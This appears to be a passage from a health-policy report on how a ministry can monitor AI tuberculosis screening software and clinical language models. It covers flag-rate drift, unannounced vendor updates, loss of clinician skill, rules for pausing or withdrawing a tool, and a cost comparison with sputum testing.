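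### What the share of patients flagged can reveal

Every clinic can count how many people its software flags. The table shows what a clinic could learn from that count if 2% of people there have tuberculosis and the software starts with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In one row, all scores drift downwards, as might happen after a change of X-ray machine, so sensitivity falls to 75% and specificity rises to 88%.

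| What has changed | Flagged per 1,000 | Share of those flagged who are ill | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 214 | 8.4% | 2 of 20 |
| Specificity falls to 75% | 263 | 6.8% | 2 of 20 |
| Tuberculosis becomes twice as common | 228 | 15.8% | 4 of 40 |
| All scores drift downwards | 133 | 11.3% | 5 of 20 |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 208 | 5.8% | 8 of 20 |

The count is good at detecting a rise in false alarms or a general shift in the scores, because most people the software flags are well. It is almost useless for detecting the most dangerous change, shown in the last row, where the software misses four times as many cases but flags only six fewer people. This could happen if more patients had HIV, since the software did worse in that group in South Africa.

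Counting positive sputum tests helps only a little. If tuberculosis became a third less common and the software worked as before, it would flag 209 people and find 12 cases, almost the same as the 208 and 12 in the last row. Only testing people the software did not flag can show whether tuberculosis has become less common or the software is failing.

The ministry should look at each clinic separately. If one clinic in forty falls from flagging 21% of people to 10%, the average over all forty falls by less than 0.3 percentage points. But with forty clinics, some will look unusual by chance. Limits that a normal clinic crosses one month in twenty would cause about two false alarms a month. If each clinic sees 500 people a month, limits of about 5.5 points either side of its usual rate would cause roughly one false alarm a year. These wider limits would take longer to catch a moderate problem,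 so the ministry could also investigate when a clinic stays three or four points off for two months running.

### Updates without notice

A faulty machine changes the share of people flagged in one clinic, whereas a change in all clinics on the same day most likely means the supplier has updated the software. Across forty clinics that each screen 500 people a month, a downward drift in scores like the one in the table would mean 60 more missed cases a month.

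The ministry can find many of these people if the clinics have kept the films and recorded which version read each one. It can run the old version on the films from the affected weeks and call back anyone flagged by the old version but not the new one. Without the old version, the ministry would have to lower the new one's threshold and call back many more people.

Language models need a different alarm, because there is no single share of patients flagged to track. The ministry could write 100 local cases with agreed answers and run them through the model every week. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed its answer to 25.5% of radiology examination questions when asked them again some months later. Some of that change may be random, so the ministry should first run the cases several times in one day to see how much the answers vary. Guan and colleagues also warn that an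 update that improves one skill can weaken another, so a supplier's statement that a new version is better overall doesn't show that it handles malaria in children as well as before.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use a tool every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In 2025 the Polish team reported that experienced specialists found growths that can become cancer in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. The finding is a good reason to check for the same effect elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

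In a low-resource clinic, the effect of staff losing diagnostic skill depends mainly on whether the software stays. Suppose clinical officers find 60% of tuberculosis cases unaided and the software finds 90%, but the software is unavailable one day in ten. After some years, the officers' unaided figure falls to 45%. The clinic still finds 85.5% of cases overall, slightly less than the 87% it would find if the officers had kept their skill. If the supplier leaves, however, the clinic finds only 45%, compared with 60% before it had the software.

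New staff are a bigger worry, since they may never learn to read a film. One day a week, a clinic could have officers write down their own reading before they see the score. It could also ask each officer to read 20 of the stored test films twice a year without help. The results for one officer would be rough, but the average for a whole district would show a decline if there were one. These exercises take perhaps a few hours a month, which is time well spent if the ministry is not sure it can keep the software.

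### When to pause, withdraw or replace

The ministry should write its rules for stopping use of the tool before clinics start using it, because once something goes wrong, the supplier, the donor and the officials who chose the tool will all have reasons to explain the problem away. The ministry should also say what care patients will get while the tool is off.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
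| One clinic's share flagged moves outside the agreed limits | The clinic goes back to its earlier care until somebody has checked the machine |
| The supplier changes the version without notice | All clinics pause while the ministry runs the new version on its stored films |
| Drugs run out, or the wait for treatment passes an agreed length | Clinics stop screening people without symptoms |
| An assistant's advice contributes to a death or serious injury | The ministry switches off that kind of advice until outside reviewers report |
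| A year of pooled tests shows that the tool finds fewer cases than earlier care did | The ministry withdraws it |

The nurse in charge of a clinic should be able to pause the tool without asking anyone. Restarting it should require the agreement of someone who does not work for the supplier.

A longer pause makes sense only if the tool is probably doing worse than the care that would replace it. After the downward drift in the table, the software still finds 15 of 20 cases, while unaided officers at 60% would find 12, so leaving it off because it has got worse would miss three more cases. Once a check on the stored films has confirmed this, the clinics should go back to using the software while the ministry gets the old version restored or lowers the threshold. An assistant that recommends drugs should be switched off more readily, because its errors can reach the patient the same day.

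A tool that still works well can also need to be withdrawn once something better becomes affordable. The best precedent is the HIV drug stavudine. In 2009 WHO urged countries to start phasing it out because of its lasting side effects, and by 2013 it was recommending tenofovir, even though tenofovir still cost far more.

A ministry should replace its software with a better but more expensive option if the improvement is worth more than whatever else the extra money would buy. Steel would leave that judgement to a fair process for setting health priorities, and suggests that a country without one can still ask what such a process would decide.

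A cheaper sputum test may be a better option than tuberculosis software. Suppose an X-ray with a software reading costs $2, and 20 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis. The software flags 214 people, including 18 of the 20 who have the disease. Giving all 1,000 people a sputum test would find all 20 cases, if the test missed none.

| Price of a sputum test | X-ray and software, then test those flagged | Test everyone | Cost of each extra case found |
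|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | $4,782 | $13,000 | $4,109 |
| $3 | $2,642 | $3,000 | $179 |

If a test costs $13, most ministries could find more cases by spending the difference on screening more villages. If it costs $3, they should probably stop using the software for this purpose, however accurate it is. A ministry would miss this if it reviewed its contract only by comparing rival X-ray programs.
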